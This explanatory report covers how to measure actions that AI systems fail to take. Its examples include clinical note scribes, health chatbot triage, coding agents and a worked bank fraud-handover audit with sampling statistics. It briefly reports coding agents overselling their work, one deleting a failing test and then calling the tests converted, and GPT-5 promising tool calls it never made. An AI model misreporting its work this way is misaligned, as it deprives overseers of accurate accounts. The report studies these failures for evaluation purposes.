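Researchers have studied omissions in commercial products most closely in clinical note-taking. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician checks and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Some were recordings of real British clinicians with actors as patients, some were American consultations from a public dataset, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. None of the consultations came from live use of the products or involved real patients.

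A language model first searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and proposed 13,678 candidates. The researchers dropped those that the model rated unimportant. Two models from different companies then examined the remaining 5,898, with instructions to reject any they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Two clinicians checked separate samples of these, and one upheld 20 of 21 while the other upheld 12 of 12.

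At least one finding appeared in 31.3% of notes, but many findings were errors of commission. For example, two products recorded what patients had said on the phone as physical examination results. Omissions made up 23.1% of findings, and 15.4% of notes contained at least one omission. In one case, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice and not the diagnosis.

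Earlier human audits found that omissions made up a much larger share of errors. Fox and colleagues compare three of them. Biro and colleagues found that omissions were 54% of one product's errors and 83% of another's. Anderson and colleagues found a share of 76.3% across five products. Kernberg and colleagues found 86.3%, but they tested notes that they had prompted ChatGPT-4 to write, rather than a commercial scribe.

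The counting method explains at least part of the gap. The checking models accepted 24.6% of the candidates for invented content but only 6.1% of those for omissions. They also treated a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even though a clinician looking in the proper section might not find it. This rule explained ten of the rejections in a sample of 40 rejected omissions. Language models may also have overlooked some omissions from the start, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that judges detect omissions much less reliably than false statements.

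Fox and colleagues tested how much their strictness affected the results. They had one of the same models review 1,295 of the candidates again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Of the notes in this sample, 27.8% had at least one failure under the full panel's strict rules, compared with 96.5% under the lenient rule.

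There is good reason to treat vendors' own failure counts as weak evidence, since each vendor sets the standard for judging its own product. Fox and colleagues cite a study by one vendor's research team in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the team accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Another vendor reported that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians found them in 6.2%. Both vendors disclosed both figures, but a buyer who saw only the lower one would get a much better impression of the product. Fox and colleagues don't sell a scribe, and they have published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

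### Health chatbots and emergencies

A chatbot that tells someone in a medical emergency to wait has missed the most important action it could take. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice from language models, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

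OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported a test with 60 cases written by clinicians. They created 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, and collected 960 answers. In 52% of the answers to clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department immediately.

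OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Independent researchers then tested part of this objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies, two describing an asthma attack and two describing ketoacidosis. The headline figure therefore comes from 64 answers to versions of these four cases, 33 of which were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong when given the basic version of each.

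In the original test, the chatbot also had to answer with one of four letters and was not allowed to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran six other models on the basic cases in several formats. With the original prompt, the models gave insufficiently urgent advice in 17% of their answers to the four emergencies. When the same cases were written in a patient's words and the models could answer freely, the figure was 50%. It was 21% when the cases were in a patient's words but the models had to answer with a single letter.

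The high figure for free answers doesn't necessarily mean patients would have been worse off. Every free answer counted as insufficiently urgent had recommended same-day care, which the judges put under "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no same-day level. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report back. In a real conversation, the patient might reply and then get the right advice. An auditor would need to read to the end of the session before counting a miss, and have a rule for whether "see a doctor today" is urgent enough.

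A newer test on breathing problems found lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported insufficiently urgent advice in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. The lower rates do not prove progress since ChatGPT Health, because the products, cases and scoring all differed.

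Studies of triage also have to count unnecessary actions. *CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about 10%, for non-emergencies wrongly referred to emergency care. The two figures are compatible if many people who could have stayed at home were told to see a doctor but not to seek emergency care. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* adds that chatbots trade missed emergencies against needless referrals, though no one has stated how much worse a missed emergency is.

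### Evidence from real use

Far fewer figures come from people using a system for their own purposes. Fox and colleagues describe a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted clinic notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. This is close to the 15.4% from the staged consultations, although the methods were very different. Taylor and colleagues thought their count was probably an underestimate.

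In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for analysing agents' behaviour. Some sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's staff. A judge looked for "overselling", in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test that it couldn't get to work and then reported the tests as converted.

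The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. Zhang designed the judge to avoid false alarms in this category, so these figures exclude milder cases. Some of the severe cases may not involve a missed action, because an agent can exaggerate its certainty about work it has finished.

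The Transluce figures are therefore not a miss rate for coding agents, and they may be of little use for estimating misses that involve no false statement. The gap between the two collections also shows how much a rate can depend on whose sessions the researchers read.

An older example from hospitals shows how later events can reveal when a system failed to act. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offered an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the alert with what happened to patients during 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the alert missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it went off in 18% of all stays. Epic later revised the alert.

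The sepsis alert used a statistical prediction model, not a language model, so its miss rate is not evidence about today's chatbots. But the researchers could identify patients with sepsis from hospital records whether or not the alert had gone off, so they could divide the misses by all the cases in which an alert was due. None of the studies described here of language models in ordinary use had such an independent record.

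### Why an average of these rates would mean little

The studies count different failures and divide them by different totals.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Agent opened no skill, with 1,000 irrelevant ones installed | Test runs, all with a relevant skill | 51.6% |
| Vercel | Agent never opened the documentation skill | Test cases, number not given | 56% |
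| *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* | Agent left out a security control, and the code passed its tests | All valid traces | About 8% |
| Fox and colleagues | Note contained at least one confirmed omission | All notes | 15.4% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Advice was not urgent enough | Answers to versions of four emergencies | 52% |
| Zhang | Agent severely oversold its work | All sessions, by collection | 0.1% and 1.8% |

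The rate depends heavily on what the misses are divided by. Suppose that 2,000 of the bank's 50,000 monthly sessions contain a fraud report and the agent misses 600 of them. Its miss rate is 30%, but only 1.2% of all sessions contain a miss. If reviewers also find 600 false statements, omissions make up half of all errors. If the developers then eliminate the false statements, omissions become 100% of errors, though the agent still misses 600 fraud reports. The 54% to 86.3% from the human audits of clinical notes are also shares of errors, so a hospital can't use them to work out how often its scribe leaves something out.

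The studies also differ in how they determine when an action is due. Liu and colleagues used labels that came with the tasks, while Gao and colleagues did not decide whether each review needed a skill. Fox and colleagues accepted a fact anywhere in the note, but another auditor could require it in a particular section. Clinicians labeled the emergency cases, but the result depended on how the judges classified same-day care.

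Staged cases can be easier or harder than ordinary ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the written medical cases gave exact durations and orderly histories that no real patient would produce, but also didn't let the chatbot ask for missing details. Fraud reports from the bank's customers could be vaguer than any test case, but the agent could ask what they meant. Without more audits of ordinary traffic, nobody can tell whether the staged rates are generally too high or too low.

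## How is it decided that an action was due?

A bank customer who asks "what's this payment?" may be reporting fraud or only want to know a shop's trading name, and two careful reviewers can disagree about which. A written rule settles many of these cases in advance. Advice on writing such a rule comes mostly from practitioners, and most experiments on how reviewers judge cases were done in medicine.

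### Should auditors judge steps at all?

Anthropic advises teams to grade what an agent produced and not the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. In one flight-booking test, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic thinks its solution was better for the customer. An auditor who insisted on a fixed series of steps would record missed actions in sessions like this.

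Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, so an agent that refunded the right person without checking would fail.

There is also evidence that checking only results misses many failures. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench, which tests how an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers under a written policy. They accepted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, reported policy and data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and the type of task. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16%, putting it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had scored lower on results alone.

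Many of the violations were false statements, such as invented flight details, so these percentages aren't miss rates. But some were omissions, in which GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it and then never made the tool call. GPT-5 was also the judge, and the researchers confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline successes that it had marked as faulty. They checked only sessions GPT-5 had marked, so the check doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 overlooked. Cao and colleagues also found that a few of the benchmark's task definitions left out legitimate alternatives, which gives some support to Anthropic's position.

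Some actions are required in themselves, while others are only a means to a result. An auditor can tell them apart by asking whether the company would still object to the omission if everything had turned out well. If the bank's agent changes an address without an identity check and the person turns out to be the real customer, the bank would still object, because the agent would have done the same for an impostor. Warnings and handovers are usually required in themselves too. A search is only a means to a correct answer. If a user pastes in this morning's news report and asks about it, the agent may be able to answer correctly without searching.

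If an action is required in itself, the rule should list the action and a few substitutes, and doing none of them is a miss even if the result is good. If the action is only a means to a result, the rule should specify the result, for example "the answer rests on a source published after the event", and any way of reaching it should count. Under this second kind of rule, many of the successful runs in which Liu and colleagues' agents didn't open the relevant skill would not be misses, provided that the success check covered everything the skill was for.

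Judging by the result doesn't work well when the result is hard to check. An agent that answers a news question from memory may guess right, and an auditor who can't verify each answer may prefer to require a search every time.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two teachers of a course on testing AI products, recommends judging first whether the agent met the user's goal and then examining the steps in the workflows that fail most. This is an efficient way to debug an agent, but like Amazon's goal success rate, it can pass over a required handover when the customer leaves satisfied.

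### Writing the rule

Anthropic's standard for a good test is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The bank could aim for that standard with a rule like this one.

| Part of the rule | The bank's handover rule |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The customer writes, in any words, that they did not make a payment, do not recognise one, or think someone else has used their card or account |
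| What the agent could know | The customer's messages so far, and anything the agent's tools had already returned |
| Deadline | The agent's second reply after the triggering message; it may use the first to show the payment details or ask one question |
| What counts as a handover | The session is in the fraud team's queue |
| Accepted substitutes | If the queue is closed, a card freeze plus a booked call from the fraud team; giving out the team's phone number is not enough |
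| Exceptions | The customer recognises the payment before the deadline, or a member of staff has already joined the chat |
| Unclear | The trace is incomplete, or the customer's words reasonably support both readings; the reviewer quotes the words and passes the session to a second reader |

The triggering condition depends on what the customer reports, not on whether fraud occurred. The agent can't know during the chat whether it did, and the reviewer doesn't need to know. Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, used a similar principle when they reviewed the records of English general practitioners. They counted a diagnosis as missed only if the available evidence had given the doctor an opportunity to make it correctly or sooner.

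The facts available to the agent need their own line because some are in systems it never consulted. For example, if the payment system held a fraud warning that the agent didn't look up, the bank can treat the lookup as a separate expected action with its own rule. Otherwise, reviewers would disagree about whether to blame the agent for ignoring a warning it had never seen.

hamel.dev notes that many failures around handovers occur because the agent hands over too early, too late or without the necessary context. The bank's deadline deals with lateness. A handover on the agent's fifth reply is a miss, although the reviewer should label it "late" so that the bank can distinguish it from no handover at all. Whether the agent passed on enough context is a separate question.

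A miss isn't always the model's fault. If the handover tool was broken, the reviewer still records a miss, because the customer didn't reach the fraud team, and gives the broken tool as the cause. The same applies if nobody told the agent to hand over customers with unrecognised payments. hamel.dev recommends recording such problems during review and looking for their causes later.

The "unclear" verdict keeps reviewers from guessing. Anthropic similarly recommends letting model judges answer "Unknown" when they have too little information. But reviewers could use "unclear" to avoid hard decisions, which is hamel.dev's objection to five-point scales. The bank's rule therefore requires them to quote the ambiguous words and send the session to someone else. The bank should report the number of unclear sessions along with the miss rate.

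Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues instead graded each missed opportunity as possible, likely or certain, depending on the strength of the evidence. Their reviewers agreed on 89 missed opportunities, but only 32 of these were rated likely or certain by both. Reporting only the total would have hidden how many of the findings were tentative.

Reviewers should also record why they reached a verdict. Salesforce's *Triage Agent Responses*, a training unit for designers of AI agents, has reviewers give a pass, a fail or "N/A" and note the place in the conversation and the behaviour they observed. For a fail, they also write what the agent should have done. "N/A" would cover the bank's sessions in which no handover was due.

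### Four sessions under the rule

In these invented sessions, the fraud team's queue was open and the agent did not hand the customer over.

| Session | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The customer writes that £300 left their account at a cash machine in Leeds, where they have never been. The agent freezes the card and gives the fraud team's number. | Due, miss. The freeze is useful, but the queue was open, so no substitute was acceptable. |
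| B | The customer asks why their £9.99 subscription appears twice. The agent explains that one entry is still pending. | Not due. The customer knows the payment and is asking about billing. |
| C | The customer doesn't recognise a payment to "Norvale Ltd". In its first reply, the agent explains that Norvale runs car parks, and the customer remembers parking there. | Not due. The customer recognised the payment before the deadline. |
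| D | The customer asks, "What is this £42 to Norvale Ltd?" The agent explains that Norvale runs car parks. The customer writes "ok" and leaves. | Unclear. |

One reader of session D may argue that people ask what a payment is because they don't recognise it. Another may take "ok" to mean that the customer remembered the car park. Both readings are possible under the rule, so the bank has to choose between them. The bank could add to the rule that a question about a payment counts as a report unless the customer, having seen the details, confirms that the payment is theirs.

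This addition would make a handover due for some customers who had remembered the car park but didn't mention it. The fraud team would get more needless chats, and the bank would have to decide whether catching more real reports is worth that. If so, it should give the rule a new version number and judge the affected sessions again.

### Hiding what happened afterwards

Suppose the customer in session D phoned three days later, after losing another £900. A reviewer who knows this will find it hard to see the original question as ambiguous, because people who know how something ended overestimate how predictable it was (**hindsight bias**). The reviewer may also judge the decision by its result rather than by the information available at the time (**outcome bias**).

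*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch doctors. Each doctor rated the care in four written cases, each randomly assigned a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who saw no ending considered the care adequate, compared with 88% of those who saw a good ending and 44% of those who saw a bad one. Doctors who saw the bad ending also put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who saw no ending.

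A good outcome can also make poor work look adequate. In a chest pain case that the researchers chose as an example of poor care, 8% of doctors considered the care adequate when they weren't told the outcome, compared with 24% when they were told it was good. A reviewer at the bank who sees that a customer lost no money may therefore overlook an action the model should have taken. But the outcome made no significant difference in a headache case with excellent care.

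van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested judgements of an omission in particular. In each of their six cases, a trainee doctor failed to consider or test for a second plausible diagnosis. The 62 supervisors gave this omission an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the ending alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. The supervisors scored each trainee again after writing feedback, and the scores did not change significantly. Simply thinking harder about a case may not remove the bias.

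*Investigators are human too*, a study of how people judge healthcare incidents, complicates this. People assigned staff more responsibility when the outcome was worse, but they did not rate the incident as more avoidable. Avoidability ratings were about 4 out of 5 for every outcome, and the paper suggests that hindsight may have raised them all.

The remedy is to have the reviewer judge the session up to the decision point before seeing what followed. At the bank, the review software could show a session one message at a time. After each customer message, the reviewer records whether a handover has become due, and only then sees the agent's reply. When the deadline passes, the reviewer records whether the agent handed over. The software then reveals the rest of the chat, the agent's stated reason for not handing over and any later loss. The reviewer can then add notes but can't change the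 verdict.

Stopping after every customer message is slower than stopping once, but if the only stop came just after a suspicious remark, the reader would know where to look. The bank also needs to mix other sessions in with those it picked because of a later loss. Otherwise the reader can guess how a session ended just from being asked to review it.

The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Plaum and colleagues showed that doctors judge differently when they don't know the ending, but they didn't test a review that reveals the ending in stages. All these experiments concerned human care, so the size of the effect in reviews of AI sessions is unknown.

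### How far do reviewers agree?

Two readers may still disagree when neither knows how a session ended. To find out how often they disagree, auditors have two people judge the same sessions independently, a method called double reading. Suppose two of the bank's reviewers read 100 sessions that had no handover.

| | Reader B: due | Reader B: not due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: due** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
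| **Reader A: not due** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 sessions, which sounds good. But both readers say "not due" most of the time, so they would often agree by chance. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By chance, both readers would say "due" in 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of sessions and "not due" in 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%, for a total of 80.4%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. If reader B had marked every session "not due" without reading any of them, they would still have agreed on 90 sessions, but kappa would be 0.

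Even kappa can overstate agreement when reviewers judge several questions at once. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues had pairs of GPs independently read the records of 2,064 consultations and classify each as having no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis, or a missed opportunity. Kappa was 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies. But of the 207 consultations in which at least one reader saw a missed opportunity, both saw one in only 35 (16.9%). The published counts give a kappa of about 0.25 for whether the doctor had missed an opportunity.

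Despite this disagreement, the readers' overall rates were similar. The first readers found missed opportunities in 6.6% of consultations and the second readers in 5.1%, but mostly in different consultations. An audit with only one reader would have produced a believable rate, even though a second reader would have rejected most of the cases behind it.

Agreement rose when the pairs discussed the disputed cases, reaching 89 of the 105 consultations in which at least one reader still saw a missed opportunity. One reader may have pointed out evidence that the other had overlooked, or one may have given way. The same GP, who had over 30 years' experience, was in every pair, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the results towards that GP's views. Practice didn't clearly improve independent agreement on missed opportunities, which was 19.8% in the first half of the review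 sessions and 13.2% in the second, though the numbers were small.

Reviewers agree much better on whether something happened than on whether it was due. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, two physicians checked what clinicians had done after alerts about high blood pressure. Their kappa was 0.96 for whether the clinician had acted, but 0.45 for the clinician's documented reason for changing nothing. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found a similar gap. Repeated reviews agreed fairly well on whether a patient had suffered harm from care (0.66) but hardly better than chance on whether the harm was preventable (0.03). This comparison covered only 19 records, so the second figure is very uncertain. Both studies support recording whether an action was due separately from whether it happened, because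 reviewers will mostly disagree about whether it was due.

Omissions in chatbot answers may be just as hard to identify. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* examined 96 answers about a childhood disease of the blood vessels. When the researchers revised their scores, they removed 12 omissions and added 15. The total rose only from 13 to 16, but they counted just one answer as an omission both times. The two rounds may have used different criteria, so this isn't a reliable measure of disagreement, but it does show that similar totals can hide almost entirely different sets of answers.

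When agreement is low, hamel.dev recommends finding the part of the rule that caused each dispute, adding a definition or example, and judging the affected cases again. If the readers still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guide for studies that review patient records, includes a similar model example, in which disputed cases go to an expert reviewer. Auditors should calculate kappa from the independent verdicts, before any discussion. They can use the same calculation to measure agreement between a person and a model judge.

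For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends having a single expert decide everything. This is quicker and avoids arguments, but one person can be consistent and still count actions as missed that few others would. The bank could let its fraud expert make the final decisions and have a colleague independently read some of the same sessions to learn how much its miss rate depends on that expert. This will matter if someone else does the next audit.

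### Reading without a list

A rule finds only the misses that somebody thought to define, even if every reviewer applies it identically. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect violations of expert norms that nobody has written down. A guide on hamel.dev warns that reviewers with a detailed list may concentrate on its items and overlook other problems. Reviewers' idea of good work also changes as they read, which the guide calls "criteria drift".

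The guide therefore recommends reading some sessions without a list. A person who knows the product writes a free note on anything that seems wrong and afterwards groups similar notes. The guide suggests reading at least 30 sessions this way before asking a model for suggestions, because the model's guesses could bias the reader. The reader continues until new sessions reveal no new kinds of failure, usually after 100 or more. These numbers come from practical experience, not from experiments.

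Missing actions are easier to notice if the person reading the session stops before each of the agent's replies, writes down what a good employee would do next, and then compares that with what the agent did.

Suppose one of the bank's reviewers reads a session in which a customer asks how to raise their transfer limit and mentions that "someone from your security team" has told them to move their savings to a safe account. The agent explains how to raise the limit. Under the handover rule, no action was due, because the customer recognises every payment and intends to make the next one personally. But a good employee would have spotted a common scam, warned the customer and called in the fraud team.

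The reviewer's note gives the bank a new expected action, but the bank has to write a rule before it can calculate a miss rate, including which words should trigger the warning and whether a warning is enough without a handover. It can then apply the rule to stored sessions to find out how often the agent missed such cases. It should report this rate separately from the rate for unrecognised payments, since the overall miss rate could rise merely because the bank had started looking for something new.

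## Which sessions are read, and how is the miss rate worked out?

With a written rule, the bank's reviewers can judge any session they open. But the agent handled 50,000 sessions last month, and the reviewers have time for about 900. How they pick those 900 determines whether the bank gets a miss rate or only a collection of examples. Most of the methods below are ordinary sampling statistics. The closest practical experience comes from lawyers, who search huge collections for relevant documents and may have to show a court how many they missed.

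### Three ways to pick 900 sessions

In a **simple random sample**, every session has the same chance of selection. This is the easiest design to defend, but most of the bank's sessions have nothing to do with fraud. The full calculation below puts the number of due sessions at about 2,100 a month, or 4.2%, so 900 random sessions would include only about 38 of them. If the agent missed 14 of the 38, the estimated miss rate would be 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 54%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in at least 95% of samples.)

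A precise estimate of the miss rate would take far more reading. Herbert Roitblat, a specialist in document search, estimates that a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 400 relevant items (comments reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search*, 2012). The bank would have to read about 9,500 randomly chosen sessions to find 400 in which an action was due.

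A **flagged sample** consists of sessions that look suspicious because of, for example, a complaint, a keyword or a later loss to fraud. Reviewers find many more misses per hour this way. In the bank's example, one in five of the sessions that the screen marks as likely misses is a miss, compared with about one in 65 of all sessions without a handover.

A **stratified sample** combines the two approaches. The auditors divide all the sessions into groups, draw a random sample from each, and weight each result to reflect the size of its group. A good screen produces groups that contain different shares of the items of interest, and *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) explains that stratifying makes estimates more accurate when the groups differ in this way.

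### Why flagged sessions can't give a miss rate

Suppose the screen marks 3,000 of the sessions without a handover as likely misses. The reviewers read 300 of these and find 60 misses, which suggests about 600 misses among all 3,000. The agent also made 1,350 correct handovers.

If the other 45,500 sessions contain no misses, the miss rate is 600 out of 1,950, or 31%. If one in ten of them is a miss, the rate is 5,150 out of 6,500, or 79%. The marked sessions look the same in both cases, so the bank can't find out which rate is correct by reading all 3,000 of them.

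People who search for something also tend to overestimate how much of it they have found. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Since 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, their results probably looked good to them. The experiment used keyword searches, and a screen based on a language model may do much better, but the bank can't know that without reading some of the sessions its screen rejected.

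Flagged samples are also unreliable for tracking changes over time. If the developers improve the screen, or the bank makes its complaint form easier to find, reviewers will find more misses even though the agent hasn't changed.

Every audit therefore needs a random sample that includes unflagged sessions. The sample lets auditors estimate what the screen overlooks, and it may also reveal kinds of misses that nobody thought to screen for.

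### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers call this check an **elusion test**. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and it usually finds them with keywords or with software that learns from reviewers' decisions. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the search left out, known as the "null set". The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant.

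The test suits any kind of search. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that the court in *City of Rockford* required it even though the parties had agreed to search only by keyword. The law firm Sidley quotes a court-appointed expert who puts the typical sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

Some lawyers use a pass-or-fail version. They decide in advance what elusion rate they can tolerate, use it to calculate a sample size, and pass the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Roitblat published a formula for the sample size in *Search and Information Retrieval Science* (2007). If the bank could tolerate a miss in 0.1% of the sessions its screen rejected, it would have to read about 3,000 of those sessions and find no misses.

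A low elusion rate can mislead on its own. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant. A review that finds none of them has failed completely, but its elusion rate is only 1%. Similarly, if the bank's screen marked nothing, only about 1.6% of the rejected sessions would be misses.

e-Discovery Team provides a real example, though with very small numbers. The blog's author had searched 699,082 emails and other documents. A random sample of 1,507 documents before the search contained two relevant ones, and a sample of 1,065 from the documents left over contained one. The elusion rate was therefore about 0.1%, which sounds excellent. But Roitblat calculated from the same figures that the search had found only about 28% of the relevant documents. He also noted that the difference between the two samples was not statistically significant, so neither conclusion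 is secure.

An elusion rate is useful only when auditors multiply it by the size of the discarded pile and compare the result with what the search found. That comparison is still unreliable if they don't check the other piles too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for document-review specialists, works through an invented case with five million documents. Sampling only the discarded pile suggests that the review found 76% of the relevant documents. Also sampling the documents that human reviewers had read lowers the figure to 37%, mostly because the reviewers had rejected many relevant ones. The article also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the software estimated the share found at 100% from its discarded pile, while an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection put it at 64%.

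The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on the other side. Courts have ordered such checks, however. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, parties using this kind of software had to sample three piles:

- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer had rejected
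- 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them

An expert then read all 3,000 in one batch without knowing which pile each came from. Grossman, who worked on the order as the court's special master, later proposed a smaller version with Cormack. It used samples of 400, 400 and 1,600.

The bank should also sample the sessions set aside at each step, because they may include ones where the model should have acted. For example, if a model judge reads the 3,000 likely misses first and clears 2,000 of them, people have to read some of those 2,000 as a separate group.

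### The bank's miss rate, step by step

The bank divides its sessions into three groups and reads 300 from each. This example assumes the human reviewers' verdicts are always right. If a model judge gave the verdicts, the bank would also have to correct for the judge's errors.

| Group | Sessions | Read | Found | Each session read represents | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 1,500 | 300 | 270 warranted handovers | 5 sessions | 1,350 correct handovers |
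| Not handed over, likely miss | 3,000 | 300 | 60 misses | 10 sessions | 600 misses |
| Not handed over, unlikely miss | 45,500 | 300 | 1 miss | about 152 sessions | about 152 misses |

The estimated number of misses is 600 + 152 = 752. Adding the 1,350 correct handovers gives 2,102 sessions in which a handover was due, so the miss rate is 752 ÷ 2,102, or about 36%.

The weights matter because the one miss in the largest group represents 152 sessions. The reviewers found 61 misses and 270 correct handovers. Pooling these results without weights would count that miss as a single session and give a miss rate of 61 ÷ 331, or 18%, which is half the proper estimate.

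Reading a sample of the handovers also matters, because the log lists them all but doesn't show which were warranted. If the bank assumed that all 1,500 were warranted, it would put the miss rate at 33%. The sample shows that about 150 were undue actions, which the bank will want to know before it tells the agent to hand over more customers.

The reviewers should get all 900 sessions in one shuffled batch, with no sign of which group each came from. Grossman and Cormack cite several studies showing that knowing a document's group influences reviewers, and that the order of the documents can too. At the bank, someone who knows that a session came from the "unlikely" group may skim it. Showing sessions one message at a time also helps, because it keeps reviewers from seeing a handover too early.

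### How much depends on one session

The one miss reviewers found in the largest group accounts for a fifth of all the estimated misses, and with slightly different luck they might have found none or three.

An exact 95% interval gives a plausible range for the number of misses in the group. The upper limit is the share of misses at which a sample of 300 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing one miss or none, and the lower limit is the share at which it would have the same chance of containing one or more. For one miss in 300, the limits are about 0.008% and 1.84%, or 4 to 839 misses among 45,500 sessions.

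| Misses in the largest group | All misses | Due sessions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (lower limit) | 604 | 1,954 | 31% |
| 152 (estimate) | 752 | 2,102 | 36% |
| 839 (upper limit) | 1,439 | 2,789 | 52% |

These rates hold the estimates for the other two groups fixed. Those estimates are uncertain too, but less so. The bank should therefore report something like "about 36%, and plausibly from 31% to 52%".

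Finding no misses would not have proved much either. If the group contained 152 misses, about 37% of random samples of 300 would include none. Statisticians use the **rule of three** for such cases. If a random sample of *n* items contains no misses, the true share of misses could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance that *n* sessions contain no miss, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true share is *p*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. With 300 sessions, the limit is 1%, so the bank's largest group could still contain about 455 misses. The miss rate could then be as high as 44%, even though the bank would estimate 31%.

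For a similar case, in which 1,600 documents contain nothing relevant, Grossman and Cormack give a limit of 0.23%, slightly higher than the 0.19% from the rule of three. Their figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three allows the whole 5% at the upper end. With the two-sided method, the bank's limit would be about 556 misses instead of 455. Auditors can use either method, but they should use the same one in every audit.

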